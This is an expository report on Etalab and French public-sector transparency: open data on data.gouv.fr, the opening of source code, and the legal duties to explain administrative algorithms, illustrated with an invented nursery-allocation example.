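# Etalab: open data, open source and the transparency of public algorithms in France

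## What Etalab is and where it sits in the French state

Etalab is the team in the French central government that coordinates the work of getting ministries and other public bodies to put their data online for anyone to reuse. The government created it in 2011 to build a single website, the national data portal data.gouv.fr. Its remit then grew to include the source code of the programs the state runs, the algorithms that administrations use to make decisions about people, and eventually the use of AI in government. In October 2019 it became a department of DINUM, the interministerial digital directorate, which sets and steers the French state's digital strategy.

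Ministries, agencies and town halls hold the data and run the algorithms, so Etalab has to persuade them to be more open about both. The Law for a Digital Republic of 7 October 2016 ("the 2016 law") made much of what Etalab was asking for a legal duty. Etalab wrote the guidance on one of the harder duties, which is to explain an algorithm to the person whose tax bill or school place depends on it. It had no power to punish an administration that ignored the law, so its influence depended a good deal on its position within the state, which governments changed several times.

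### From a portal to a department

On 21 February 2011 the government issued two decrees. The first, *Décret n° 2011-193* (Bulletin officiel des armées, 2011), created DISIC, a directorate for the state's information systems. The second, no. 2011-194, created Etalab as a "mission", a small team with a set task. Its task, stated in the decree's title, was to create a single portal for the public data of all ministries. Etalab came under the prime minister and was attached to the secretary-general of the Government, whose office coordinates the work of the ministries.

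APIE, an agency whose job was to earn money from the state's intangible assets, was originally going to design the portal. In November 2010 the government took the project away from APIE and decided that reuse of the data would be free, so Etalab started with that policy as well as a website to build.

Etalab obtained data from ministries through a network of correspondents that it coordinated, according to the government's October 2013 reply to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 24983*. Each correspondent worked under the direct authority of their ministry's secretary-general, so the people who had to find and release the files did not report to Etalab. If a ministry delayed, Etalab could appeal to the prime minister's staff but had little other recourse.

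By the time of that reply, the government had moved Etalab into the general secretariat for the modernisation of public action (SGMAP), which it had set up in October 2012 to reform the administration. SGMAP also housed the teams for information systems and for the evaluation of public policy. The case for open data shifted with the move: Etalab's first head, Séverin Naudet, had argued mainly from the economic value of reuse, while Henri Verdier, who took over at the turn of 2013, presented openness first of all as a way to change how the state works.

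Verdier also became France's first administrator-general of data, or chief data officer. A decree of 16 September 2014 created the post, which was placed with the prime minister and attached to SGMAP, according to the Administrateur général des données' *Les données au service de la transformation de l'action publique* (2016). Etalab's *La France se dote d'un Administrateur Général des Données* (2014) described France as the first country to have such an officer at national level. The administrator-general was to coordinate what administrations did to list, govern, produce, circulate and use their data, and to report to the prime minister every year. Etalab supplied the secretariat, as OpenDataFrance's *Les acteurs publics nationaux de l'ouverture des données* describes, and coordinated France's part in the Open Government Partnership, an international group of governments that make commitments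 on transparency.

Article 4 of the 2014 decree allowed anyone to ask the administrator-general questions about the circulation of data. In the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 65377*, the deputy Lionel Tardy asked the government how people could do so.

In September 2015 the government merged DISIC, Etalab and a small incubator for digital services into one directorate, DINSIC. Verdier became its head, and Laure Lucchesi succeeded him at Etalab. DINSIC remained inside SGMAP until the government abolished that secretariat in November 2017. Two years later, the Premier ministre's *Décret no 2019-1088 du 25 octobre 2019* (2019) replaced DINSIC with DINUM. DINUM was again attached to the secretary-general of the Government, but the minister for public action and accounts had authority over it. The economy minister and the junior minister for digital affairs could also call on its services.

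The head of Etalab had been the first administrator-general, but the 2019 decree made the post part of the job of the director of DINUM, Etalab's parent body. It also repealed the 2014 decree, including the provision that had puzzled Tardy. The new text allowed public bodies to refer questions about the circulation of data to DINUM, but no longer mentioned private citizens or associations.

By September 2021, the director's title had grown to administrator-general of data, algorithms and source code. That month he sent DINUM's *Cadre interministériel d'administration de la donnée* (2021) to his counterparts in each ministry, the ministerial administrators. A prime minister's circular of 27 April 2021 had told every minister to appoint one, and had given DINUM's director the job of coordinating them with Etalab's help. The ministerial administrators continued the old network of correspondents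 under a new title and with a wider brief.

### The department in January 2025

DINUM's *Note d'organisation de la direction interministérielle du numérique* (2025), which its then director Stéphanie Schaer signed on 2 January 2025, divides the directorate into six departments, including Etalab, and a few smaller units. Etalab's first task, worded almost exactly as in the 2019 decree, is to coordinate and promote what the state and the bodies under its supervision do to list, govern, produce, circulate, use and open their data. The decree mentioned source code as a particular case of data, and the note adds algorithms.

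Etalab began with a catalogue of files. Its second, newer task is AI in public services, where it "steers and implements" the state's strategy and is also responsible for how civil servants use language models. This work has included running projects as well as coordinating them. ALLiaNCE, an incubator that helps administrations adopt AI, started inside Etalab in September 2024.

Some work that outsiders associate with Etalab belonged to another department, the operator of interministerial products, which also builds office tools for civil servants and runs a shared login service. This department supported open source as a way of making software, along with "digital commons" (software and data that several parties maintain together), while Etalab coordinated the opening of source code as a kind of public data. The chart that DINUM (2025) issued in the same month lists data.gouv.fr as a unit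 with its own head and Etalab under an interim head, Ulrich Tan, who was also running a unit called Datalab.

The latest organisation note found dates from that January. It cannot settle whether the name Etalab survived the reorganisation of 2026, described below.

### The 2016 law and the right to documents

The legal basis for open data in France is older than Etalab. A law of 17 July 1978 gave people the right to see administrative documents on request, and in a 2013 reply to the Assemblée nationale, the government treated open data as an extension of that right. With open data, the administration publishes without waiting for a request.

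The 2016 law made the second approach a general duty for larger administrations. The government put the bill online for comment before sending it to Parliament. Over 21,000 participants left 8,500 contributions and cast nearly 150,000 votes on them, according to *Dix ans après, quels défis pour …*, DINUM's account on numerique.gouv.fr of a tenth-anniversary conference in October 2026. Valérie Peugeot, who worked on the law as vice-president of the government's digital advisory council, told the conference that opening public data by default was among the law's main contributions because it had helped establish a data culture inside administrations.

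The rules are now in the code on relations between the public and the administration (CRPA). They apply to administrative documents, meaning any document that an administration produces or receives in the course of its public task, whatever its form. Reports, statistics, circulars, letters and decisions all count. So do documents held by a private company that carries out a public service, if they relate to that service. The 2016 law added source code to the list, and other articles of the same law deal with algorithms.

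Anyone may ask to see an administrative document without giving a reason, provided that it is finished and no legal secret protects it. Privacy is the most common limit. If releasing a document would harm someone's private life, only that person may have it, according to a ministerial reply to the Assemblée nationale given while Parliament was debating the 2016 bill.

An applicant first writes to the administration, and if a month passes without an answer, the silence counts as a refusal. The applicant then has two months to go to CADA, the commission on access to administrative documents, and must do so before going to court. CADA has a month to give a non-binding opinion, and the administration has another month to tell CADA what it intends to do. If the administration still refuses, the applicant can go to the administrative court, which can annul the refusal and order the release.

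The right to request documents applies to administrations of every size. The duty to publish them without being asked, which this report calls publication by default, applies only to administrations with at least 50 full-time-equivalent staff and, for local authorities, at least 3,500 inhabitants. A village of 900 people has to give its accounts to anyone who requests them, but this rule does not oblige it to put them on a website. Most of France's roughly 35,000 communes are below the threshold, while ministries, the national benefit and tax administrations and the big cities are well above it.

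### Advice without sanctions

The Premier ministre's 2019 decree founding DINUM is where one would expect to find any stronger power for Etalab, but the binding power it contains concerns large digital projects. A ministry with a digital project above a certain cost had to submit it to DINUM's director for an *avis conforme*, an opinion that the ministry must follow. Silence for a month counted as approval. For agencies and other bodies under the state's supervision, the director could only make recommendations.

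The decree's wording is weaker on data and source code. DINUM "coordinates and promotes", organises the best use of the state's data, and administers the portal. Ministries must send it any information it needs for its tasks, but the decree sets no penalty for failing to do so or for failing to publish. DINUM can audit a ministry's systems if the prime minister or a minister requests it, but it cannot fine anyone, order a file online, or take an administration to court for withholding one. The 2019 reorganisation reduced its powers, since DINSIC had been able to requisition information from administrations and DINUM could not.

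Anyone who wanted a document had to enforce the 2016 law themselves. A journalist or an association could request it, wait, go to CADA and then sue, one document at a time. Etalab could tell an administration what the law required and help it comply. This probably helped administrations that were willing but lacked the skills more than a fine would have, but it did little to change those that preferred not to publish.

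### Ariane

DINUM still exists as of 6 December 2026, but not for much longer. In May the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that it would become an authority for the state's AI and digital systems, called Ariane, and in June the council of ministers put Walter Arnaud at the head of DINUM, as reported in Le Monde Informatique's *Walter Arnaud nommé à la tête de la Dinum*. The decree followed on 26 November. Telecompaper's *French govt establishes new authority for AI and digital systems in public* describes Ariane as taking over DINUM's responsibilities, though some of them go to another body.

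SFEIR's *Ariane succède à la DINUM et pourra imposer ses outils* (2026) gives the fullest account of decree no. 2026-1087 and quotes its main provisions, though SFEIR is a digital consultancy with an obvious interest in the state's IT choices. Ariane starts on 1 January 2027, under the authority of the prime minister. The decree repeals the part of the 2019 decree that set out DINUM's tasks, including the "coordinates and promotes" clause, and replaces it with a list of 21 tasks that includes data. Ariane's director will be the state's technical director for digital matters and AI, and also administrator-general of data, algorithms and source code, a continuation of the post that Verdier first held in 2014. No director had been appointed by 28 November, but Arnaud is preparing the new authority and is the likely choice.

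The other tasks pass to a new interministerial directorate for transformation and public services, the DITSP, which has its own decree. Under the plan announced in May, the staff who would leave DINUM were mainly those working on accessibility, administrative procedures and services for the public.

Ariane's director will also have the power, which DINUM lacked, to draw up a list of shared digital tools and infrastructure that state services must use for the needs those tools cover. A ministry can get an exemption only for a limited time, by submitting a reasoned request on the ground that the shared tool falls short on security, confidentiality or availability. SFEIR considers this the real novelty of the decree, and it is much stronger than any power DINUM had over data. But it governs which software ministries use, and the provisions quoted do not extend it to publishing datasets or explaining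 algorithms.

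## How public data and source code are opened

OpenDataFrance's *Guide de l'open data* (2026) roughly defines open data as data that anyone may freely use, reuse and redistribute, which requires a usable format as well as legal permission. A ministry's working files often don't meet this definition. They may contain people's names, or column headings that only one office understands.

### From a ministry's files to data.gouv.fr

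An office first makes an inventory of what it holds so that it can decide what to publish. In the September 2021 note that set common rules for ministries, DINUM left the inventory to the ministries and offered to help them choose cataloguing software.

Next, the ministry has to look for legal and security obstacles to publication and remove those that do not protect a legal secret. It must also generally anonymise files about people before putting them online, unless a law provides otherwise. Etalab wrote a guide to using AI to pseudonymise documents, which means replacing names and other identifying details.

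A data schema makes files easier to use by specifying which columns they must have and what may go in them. If two hundred towns follow the same schema, a developer can merge their files without reworking each one. Some data changes too often for a downloadable file, so the ministry offers an API, which lets other programs fetch the data directly. In its note, DINUM required these APIs to work 98% of the time.

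Etalab wrote the Open Licence (*Licence Ouverte*), a standard licence for public data, in October 2011, and a second version followed in 2017. The licence lets anyone copy, adapt and redistribute the data free of charge, including for profit. Reusers must name the source and give the date the data was last updated.

The ministry then creates a page for the dataset on data.gouv.fr, or the portal copies the description from another portal. Each page has a quality checklist that shows, for example, whether the publisher has documented the files, named a licence and kept to the promised update schedule, and whether all the files are available. People who build something with the data can list it on the portal as a "reuse". Listing is optional, so the number of listed reuses understates the real number.

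### The property sales files

The legal step can take years, as it did for France's record of property sales. The tax administration compiles this record from land registration and the cadastre, the official register of land plots. The files, known as DVF, cover five years of sales and describe each property, according to GnDVF (2019), a group of DVF users.

Because the data came from tax records, secrecy rules applied, and Parliament widened access one group at a time. Public bodies were the first to gain access, to sales recorded in their own territory. Laws of 2014 and 2016 then gave access to property professionals and researchers, according to DS Avocats' *Open Data du Foncier* (2020). Everyone else had PATRIM, a database that Petites Affiches (2019) described as open only to limited consultation.

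A 2018 law on relations between the state and the public allowed full release. data.gouv.fr's *Demandes de valeurs foncières (DVF)* cites a decree of 28 December 2018 as the basis for publication. Gérald Darmanin, the minister for public action and accounts, announced the release at a hackathon in April 2019. GnDVF dates the opening to 24 April, while LIFTI's *Analyse sur les risques juridiques liés au caractère incomplet des données DVF* (2023) says the files were online from 19 April.

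The case for releasing the tax office's property data was partly about fairness. In *L'ouverture au public des bases de données foncières de l'administration fiscale*, Masclet de Barbarin (2019) wrote that people had long awaited the release, to make the market more transparent and put taxpayers on a more equal footing with the tax office. An inspector who doubted a declared value could look up the sale prices of similar homes more easily than the owner could. LIFTI adds that the release helped France answer a 2003 criticism by the European Court of Human Rights over expropriation.

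The national statistics office, Insee (2019), soon used the files as its example of what data.gouv.fr could do for transparency and business. A free government tool still lets people look up what nearby properties sold for over the past five years, as The Connexion's *How to see the sale price of property in France near you* describes.

However, the data has gaps, including Alsace, according to the description of one visualisation on data.gouv.fr. LIFTI thought the gaps serious enough to analyse the legal risks. In *Une aubaine pour les géographes*, Casanova Enault, Boulay and Coulon (2019) warned fellow geographers that the open files mainly served private uses such as price estimates and were not designed for research.

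The data.gouv.fr portal also lists *DVF 2018*, a copy of the 2018 sales that it collected from another site. The tax administration's own page passes every quality check, but the copy has no proper description or update schedule, some of its files are unavailable, and nobody has listed a reuse. Both pages are entries in the same catalogue, which is a reason for caution when interpreting the number of datasets.

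### The income tax calculator

Public data was easier for Etalab to open than source code, because nobody disputed that a table of figures could be an administrative document, whereas a student had to go to court to establish that software could be one.

In May 2014, an economics student in Paris emailed the tax administration to request the source code of its online income tax simulator. He had a two-month contract with Etalab to work on OpenFisca, a program that simulates taxes and benefits. The source code, the text of the program as its developers wrote it, would show exactly how the simulator calculated a tax bill. The tax administration did not give him the code, and in November he took his request to CADA, the French commission on access to administrative documents.

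The tax administration told CADA that the requested document did not exist, because the code consisted of many files that needed heavy processing before anyone could use them. In its opinion of 8 January 2015, CADA (2015) agreed that an administration need not create a new document for an applicant, but said that it could not refuse to release the existing files as they were just because they were hard to reuse. CADA classed source code as an administrative document, which anyone could request provided that its release did not hamper the investigation of tax offences. Any third-party intellectual property rights in the code could limit its reuse.

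The tax administration did not reply, and the student sued. The finance minister made two new arguments. The first was that European law on the reuse of public information excluded computer programs. The Tribunal administratif de Paris (2016) answered that the directives left national rules on access unchanged. The second was that the law covered only finished documents, and that software is never finished because it is always evolving. The court reasoned that this would defeat the right of access, and held that each version of a program is a finished document. On 10 March 2016, it gave the ministry two months to hand over the code.

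The student also asked for the versions for earlier years, but did not get them because he had not first put that request to CADA. He wanted the ministry to give the code to Etalab and publish it under a free licence as well. The court refused to order this, because under the 1978 law only the person who requests a document can receive it. The tax administration published the code a few weeks later, although the judgment had not required it to.

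The law passed in October 2016 added source code to the definition of an administrative document. It also requires larger administrations to publish online any electronic document they release to an individual applicant.

### When an administration can keep code closed

Security is the ground for refusal most likely to matter in practice. An administration can withhold a document if its release would endanger public security or the security of its own information systems. A broad reading of this exception could cover almost any program, since attackers can search published code for flaws. DINUM took a much narrower view in its 2021 note, telling developers to open new code by default from the start of a project. They were to hold back only the settings and secrets on which an application's security depends, such as passwords and encryption keys, which developers can store separately from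 the published code.

The note's other exception was for proven intellectual property constraints. The state generally owns what its own staff write, but when it hires a contractor, the administration decides in the contract which rights to acquire. If an official neglects that clause, the administration may be unable to release the code when someone asks for it years later.

For older programs, the note set priorities instead of a general duty to publish. Ministries were to start with code that mattered for the transparency of public action and code with generic parts that others could reuse.

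### Licences, contributions and code.gouv.fr

An administration that opens its code must also choose a licence from an approved list introduced by a decree of 27 April 2017. The decree allows two types of licence. Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache, let a company put the code into a closed product. Reciprocal licences, such as the GNU General Public License, require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms.

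The state also needed rules for its own developers, many of whom had never published anything. A draft open source contribution policy went out for public comment in December 2017, and the state validated the first version in February 2018, according to the policy's version history (DINUM, 2018). The policy applies to civil servants and contractors who write new software for the state. Existing programs need extra work before release, including a quality and security review and a check on who owns the rights. The policy does not cover local governments or public hospitals.

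The catalogue code.gouv.fr, which began as an Etalab site, is meant to list all the code that French administrations have published. DINUM also maintains a list of free software that it recommends to civil servants. "Free" here means that users have the right to use, study, modify and share a program, whatever its price.

### The 2021 circular and the ministries' roadmaps

By 2021 ministries had a set of duties and several catalogues, but often no senior person was responsible for either. The prime minister's April 2021 circular was meant to fix this by giving each ministry an administrator.

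In its note of that September, DINUM required each administrator to build a network of correspondents inside the ministry and keep the ministry's entries on data.gouv.fr and code.gouv.fr up to date. The administrators would meet every six months under DINUM's director. Lacking the power to impose sanctions, DINUM sensibly also published a table of the datasets, APIs and programs that ministries had promised to open and those they had actually opened, and undertook to update it every quarter.

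The government announced a further round of planning in May 2023, and DINUM helped every ministry write a roadmap for "digital and public data". By then the emphasis had shifted towards using data. DINUM (2024), in its report on 2023, lists the effective use of data to make the state more efficient as one of the state's four digital priorities. Its figures for Etalab include 38 possible uses of data identified with 15 ministerial administrators, and trials of Albert, a language model for civil servants, but no count of newly opened datasets.

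### How much administrations have published

The catalogue has nonetheless grown quickly. It held 38,000 datasets in early 2019, according to Insee, and 47,000 in DINUM's report on 2023. DINUM's *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025) reports 70,000 open datasets. Visits rose from an average of 450,000 a month in early 2019 to 12 million in 2024, though the later figure covers all data.gouv.fr sites, including newer specialised portals for weather and ecology. Programs also made over a billion API calls a month.

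Reuse is harder to measure. Insee counted 1,900 reuses listed on the portal in early 2019, or about one for every twenty datasets. The code.gouv.fr catalogue covered 20,000 public code repositories, according to DINUM's report on 2023. A repository is a folder for one project or part of one, so it can contain anything from a national tax system to a short script.

France also ranks highly in Europe. The *2025 Open Data Maturity Report* (Page, Behrooz and Presse, 2025) gave it 100%, compared with about 98% for Lithuania and Poland and an EU average of 86%. The score gives equal weight to policy, the national portal, data quality and impact. It is based on a questionnaire completed by each government's open data representatives. The researchers check the explanations and evidence submitted with the answers, but their automated tests of portals and metadata do not yet count towards the score.

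A perfect score therefore means that France has the policies and processes on the list, but it is weaker evidence of what administrations publish. European Data Portal's *Open data maturity France* (2025) records the answer "All" to a question about how far local and regional public bodies conduct open data initiatives. Yet Observatoire Data Publica (2024) cites a count of only about 1,000 local public bodies publishing open data, 868 of them local authorities.

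That count does not give a reliable compliance rate. In 2016 OpenDataFrance estimated that the law's population threshold covered nearly 3,800 communes and groupings of communes, but the 868 may include other kinds of authority and small communes that publish voluntarily. Even so, "All" seems unlikely to be right.

Local publishing is also fragile. When a shared service called Infocom94 stopped supporting open data in the Val-de-Marne, near Paris, several dozen authorities stopped publishing at once, according to OpenDataFrance's *Historique des collectivités territoriales ayant ouvert leurs données*. Most of the authorities that started publishing in 2022 were in places with strong local support, including more than 100 communes in Brittany. Small communes seem to need practical help more than reminders of their legal duty.

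### Quality, upkeep and the free software dispute

In October 2026, ten years after the law, DINUM's leadership argued that the amount administrations publish was no longer the main problem. DINUM's *Dix ans après* reports that its director, Walter Arnaud, thinks the state should now launch fewer new initiatives and make existing ones more coherent. Data needs documentation and regular updates before people can use it, and code needs maintenance and security. *Dix ans après* also presents AI as a reason to care more about data quality.

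There is good evidence for DINUM's diagnosis. *Chiffres clés sur l'ouverture et utilisation des données de mobilité* (2025), from the transport regulator ART, reported travel data feeds that were out of date or empty. An empty feed satisfies a duty to publish but is useless to a passenger. The diagnosis fits ministries better than town halls, however, because many town halls have not yet published any files.

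Outside critics have focused on the software the state buys. Article 16 of the 2016 law directs administrations to "encourage" the use of free software and open formats. Campaigners and members of several parties had wanted the law to give free software priority, but the government and Parliament refused. According to LaLIST's *Dix ans après la loi République numérique* (2026), the association that represents free software companies complained on the law's tenth anniversary that free software still received a tiny share of state spending.

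Fermigier (2026), in *Logiciel libre*, sets out the case of the association CNLL, using figures from a parliamentary inquiry. Administrations spend about €1.5 billion a year on software from non-European suppliers, at least €1 billion of it on products that have a free-software equivalent. Purchases of Microsoft products through the state's central buying agency rose from €233 million in 2024 to €293 million in 2025. DINUM's free software team has never had more than three full-time posts. However, the Assemblée nationale inquiry's report, adopted in July 2026, finds that ministries rely mainly on French suppliers for their specialist applications, so dependence on non-European suppliers varies by type of software.

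The inquiry recommended replacing encouragement with a binding rule. The CNLL wants state administrations to buy free software unless they publish a written justification, which Ariane would review before they sign a contract. Its members would profit from such a rule, but Fermigier makes a fair point that stronger wording alone would not be enough. The defence ministry gave free software priority in a 2006 directive, then signed a contract with Microsoft three years later without a call for tenders. Nobody outside the ministry was responsible for making it justify that choice.

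A decree of March 2026 requires DINUM to check compliance with article 16 when it issues its binding opinion on large digital projects. The opinion now also covers collaborative office suites that cost more than €2 million a year. Other software purchases are not subject to this check.

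## What an administration must explain about an algorithm, and how

Source code can show a programmer how a system reaches its results, but few parents refused a nursery place could use it. Under other articles of the 2016 law, an administration that uses an algorithm to make or prepare a decision about someone must state this on the decision and, if the person asks, explain how it applied the algorithm to their case. Administrations above the size threshold must also publish the rules of their main algorithms.

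Etalab published a guide to these duties in March 2019. *Les algorithmes publics*, the version now on data.gouv.fr, has three parts, which cover what administrations use algorithms for, why they should account for them, and what the law requires. Etalab argues that administrations should be accountable for public algorithms because these often apply the law and people usually have no alternative to them.

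The guide is partly out of date. The repository that holds its files, Etalab's *algorithmes-publics* (2019), was last updated on 24 May 2023. The guide's legal section goes no further than rules Parliament passed in 2018, so it omits the EU's 2024 regulation on AI.

### Deciding whether the duties apply

An administration first has to work out whether it has an algorithm. Etalab's *Expliquer les algorithmes publics* (2023) defines the word broadly enough to include an Excel workbook or a scoring grid on paper. The duties to explain an algorithm apply if the administration uses it for individual decisions, meaning decisions about a named person or organisation, and no legal secret protects it. A private body that runs a public service has the same duties.

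The guide includes a quiz on eight real cases. The duties apply to the calculation of the state's main grant to local authorities, because the recipient of an individual decision can be a public body. They don't apply to La Bonne Boîte, an online service that points jobseekers to firms likely to hire, because the employment agency decides nothing about them. A call centre that ranks requests for a doctor by urgency is also covered. Etalab cited a CADA opinion that treated the sorting of emergency calls in Paris as an individual decision. This is a broad reading of the term, since the caller never receives a letter.

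The duties apply whether the software decides alone or helps a human make the final decision, an arrangement Etalab calls decision support.

### An invented example: nursery places by points

In an invented example, a town of 12,000 people has 40 nursery places and 120 applications. Software ranks the applications, and a committee chaired by a councillor makes the decisions. Etalab used a similar case to illustrate decision support in its June 2020 slides for administrations.

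The town council has chosen four criteria. The software rates each family from 0 to 10 on each one, multiplies the rating by a weight and adds up the results, so the maximum score is 100. One family's score looks like this:

| Criterion | How the town rates it | Weight | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work or training | 10 if every parent at home works or trains, 5 if one of two does, otherwise 0 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
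| Household income | 10 in the lowest band, 5 in the middle band, 0 in the highest | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Brother or sister at the nursery | 10 if yes, 0 if no | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Time on the waiting list | 1 for each full month, up to 10 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

The total is (4 × 10) + (3 × 5) + (2 × 0) + (1 × 7) = 62, which puts the family 47th. The committee follows the ranking and refuses the application. The last family to get a place scored 66.

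### The notice on the decision

Article L.311-3-1 of the CRPA requires the town to put an explicit notice on its refusal. The Premier ministre's *Décret no 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017) requires the notice to state the algorithm's purpose and the person's right to obtain its rules and the main features of how the administration applied them. The notice must also explain how to request this information and how to go to CADA if necessary.

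The Senate added this notice to the 2016 law against the government's advice, according to *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025). Senators argued that people could not use a right to ask about an algorithm if they did not know it existed.

data.gouv.fr's *Fiche pratique : l'obligation de mention explicite* offers a model notice, last updated on 2 October 2020, with blanks for the purpose, a link to the rules and a contact. The invented town could adapt it as follows:

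> The town prepared this decision using an algorithm that ranks applications for nursery places by points. You can read the algorithm's rules on the town's website or request them from the early childhood office at the town hall. You can also ask the office to explain how we applied them to your application. If we do not answer within one month of receiving your request, you have two months to refer the matter to CADA, the commission on access to administrative documents.

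The notice should appear online as well as on the letter, according to Etalab, and the recipient must be able to see it easily.

### The individual explanation

If the parents write back, the town owes them an individual explanation. Article R.311-3-1-2, which the 2017 decree added to the CRPA, lists four things it must contain, in a form the person can understand:

- how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision;
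- the data it processed and where they came from;
- the parameters, with any weights, as applied to the person's situation;
- the operations the algorithm carried out.

The town's reply might read:

> **Contribution.** The software ranked all 120 applications. The committee then made the decision and, in your case, followed the ranking. **Data and sources.** We took your work situation from the certificates you sent us, your income from the tax administration, and your application date from the online form. The nursery's register shows no brother or sister enrolled. **Parameters and weights.** You received 40 points for work (10 × 4), 15 for income (5 × 3), none for a brother or sister (0 × 2) and 7 for waiting time (7 × 1), for a total of 62. **Operations.** The software multiplied each rating by its weight, added the results and sorted the applications from highest score to lowest. You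 ranked 47th, and there were 40 places. The last family to receive a place scored 66.

The parents can now check whether the town has put them in the right income band. They can also see that a longer wait would not have been enough, because the maximum of 10 points for waiting would have brought them only to 65. But the decree does not expressly require the town to disclose the last successful score, which parents would most want to know, so a town could arguably leave it out and still meet all four requirements.

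Etalab's guide repeats the four requirements but gives no sample reply. *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024), a report by the Défenseur des droits, France's rights ombudsman, recommends adding examples to the guide, along with more material suited to local authorities. It also recommends training staff to recognise requests for an explanation, since people do not always cite the relevant articles of the CRPA.

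### Publishing the rules and making an inventory

Article L.312-1-3 requires administrations above the size threshold to publish the rules of the main algorithms behind their individual decisions. Etalab takes "main" to mean algorithms that affect many people or have significant effects on a particular group. Etalab's 2020 checklist puts a list of algorithms first, before the notices and the replies to individuals. This order makes sense because an office has to know that a decision involves an algorithm before it can add a notice to it.

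Administrations struggled to make these lists, partly because nobody had told them what to include. In the summer of 2020 Etalab brought together volunteers from the education ministry, customs and the cities of Antibes and Lyon, who worked on the problem until December. Soizic Pénicaud (2021) described their work in the Open Government Partnership's *Building Public Algorithm Registers*.

The group found it hard to say what counted as an algorithm. It advised asking each office what decisions it makes every day, then working backwards to find any algorithmic steps. The staff who used the tools had most of the knowledge, but an inventory also needed lawyers, technical teams and data protection officers, so the person in charge needed a clear mandate from someone senior. Resources were also scarce. Lyon chose to start with its social affairs departments, which make decisions about vulnerable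 people.

Etalab published the resulting template in February 2021. It asks who is responsible for the algorithm, how it fits into the decision, whom the decision affects and how the algorithm works. For the nursery, a shortened entry could look like this:

| Part of the template | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Administration | Early childhood office, with a contact address and the date of the last update |
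| Decision | Ranks applications when there are more families than places. The office runs it before the committee meets. Decision support. Legal basis: the council's vote on the criteria |
| Impact | 120 decisions a year about families with a child under three. A refusal can make it harder for a parent to work |
| Workings | Uses work certificates from parents, income from the tax administration, the nursery register and application dates. People wrote the rules; there is no machine learning. Multiplies four ratings by weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, adds them and sorts the scores. Links to the full rating scale and the source code |

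The last row is the most important legally. If the town wrote only that it "ranks families by social criteria", it would have listed the algorithm without publishing its rules.

Antibes used the template to publish an inventory of seven algorithms. The group left open where administrations should publish their inventories and with what tools. Etalab hoped to turn the template into a data schema. In its *Plan d'action pour un Gouvernement Ouvert* (2021), DINUM committed to helping ministries use the template and noted that the first volunteers had ended up questioning their own procedures.

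### Decisions made without a human

Stricter rules apply when software makes the whole decision using personal data. The data protection law of 6 January 1978 originally banned such decisions, and in 2018 Parliament created a broad exception for administrations. The government's main example was income tax, where it saw no need for an official to approve each calculation.

The exception, now in article 47 of the 1978 law, applies only if the administration masters the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled their case. The administration may not base the decision on sensitive data such as health information, and anyone who appeals must be able to get a human to intervene. Since 1 July 2020, a fully automated decision without the explicit notice has been void.

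If the invented town abolished its committee and let the software send refusals, it would have to meet all these conditions. It could not then add a child's disability as a fifth criterion, even to give that child priority.

Keeping the committee might not be enough to avoid the stricter rules if its members merely sign the list. The Défenseur des droits suggests considering a test, proposed by the legal scholar Liane Huttner, based on the algorithm's result instead of the human's role. The rules for full automation would apply if the result were clear, precise and complete enough to serve as the decision by itself. This test would be harder to evade than one based only on whether a human was present, but it is not current law.

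The Senate's law committee wanted to apply the nullity rule to every decision based on an algorithm. The government restricted it to fully automated decisions, arguing in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement no 10* that the notice could be a substantive safeguard under EU data protection law only for such decisions.

Ducros and colleagues think this was a mistake, because the 2016 text probably already allowed courts to annul partly automated decisions that lacked the notice. Courts have mostly disagreed. In 37 of the judgments in the study, judges treated the notice as a formality that did not affect the decision's legality. Only one judgment in the study annulled a decision because the notice was missing. In December 2022, the court in Cergy-Pontoise annulled a demand to repay housing benefit on that ground. Parents in the invented town would therefore probably not get their refusal annulled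 just because the town had forgotten the notice.

### Systems that learn

A group of senators challenged the 2018 law, and France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, upheld the exception for automated decisions in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018). The court concluded from the duty to explain that an administration cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the administration's control and validation.

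The court excluded systems that keep adjusting themselves to new cases without anyone approving the changes. This does not rule out a machine-learning model, which derives its rules from examples, if the administration trains it, checks it and then leaves it unchanged. The administration must still be able to explain the model, which may be the harder condition. Etalab concluded in its guide that administrations may use machine learning they cannot explain only for decision support, with a human involved.

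The Défenseur des droits doubts that even this is lawful, and the wording of the 2017 decree supports the doubt. An administration must give people the parameters and weights applied to their case even when a human makes the final decision. Suppose the invented town replaced its four weights with a model trained on ten years of committee decisions. The town could perhaps estimate how much income had counted against a family, but it might be unable to give the exact weight, because a trained model can spread the influence of income over thousands of internal numbers. The Défenseur des droits asked the government to settle which systems administrations may use for partly automated decisions.

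The EU's AI regulation also gives people a right to an explanation, whether or not a human took part in the decision. The explanation must be clear and relevant, and cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An administration using a learning system could provide this more easily than exact weights. But the right covers only AI systems that the regulation classes as high-risk, and the French duties continue to apply alongside it.

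### Secrets

An administration can withhold information about an algorithm on the same security grounds that apply to source code, and also to protect national defence, foreign policy or the government's deliberations. According to the Défenseur des droits, CADA interprets the computer security exception strictly and expects specific evidence of a risk.

The exception for detecting and preventing offences has proved broader. Etalab used it in the quiz to exempt the software that helps the tax administration choose whom to check for fraud. CADA accepted the same exception for the family benefits agency's current risk score, but not for versions no longer in use. A separate law protects the deliberations of teaching staff who select university applicants.

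If a contractor owns the code, the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, requires its consent before the administration can release it.

None of these secrets would justify hiding the nursery weights. The town must still protect other families' privacy, so it can give the last successful score but not the income or work situation of the family that received it.

### Scores that only select people for inspection

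Some administrations use a score to choose whom to inspect. An official then examines the file and may demand money back. The administration must mention the score only if the algorithm was a basis for that demand.

French courts have nearly always held that the contested decision was not based on an algorithm. Ducros and colleagues studied 163 rulings from June 2022 to August 2024 that cited article L.311-3-1, almost all of them about welfare payments. The judges usually reasoned that the score triggered the inspection, but the demand for repayment was based on what the official found. In five cases they also faulted the claimant for failing to prove that an algorithm had played a part, although the administration held that information.

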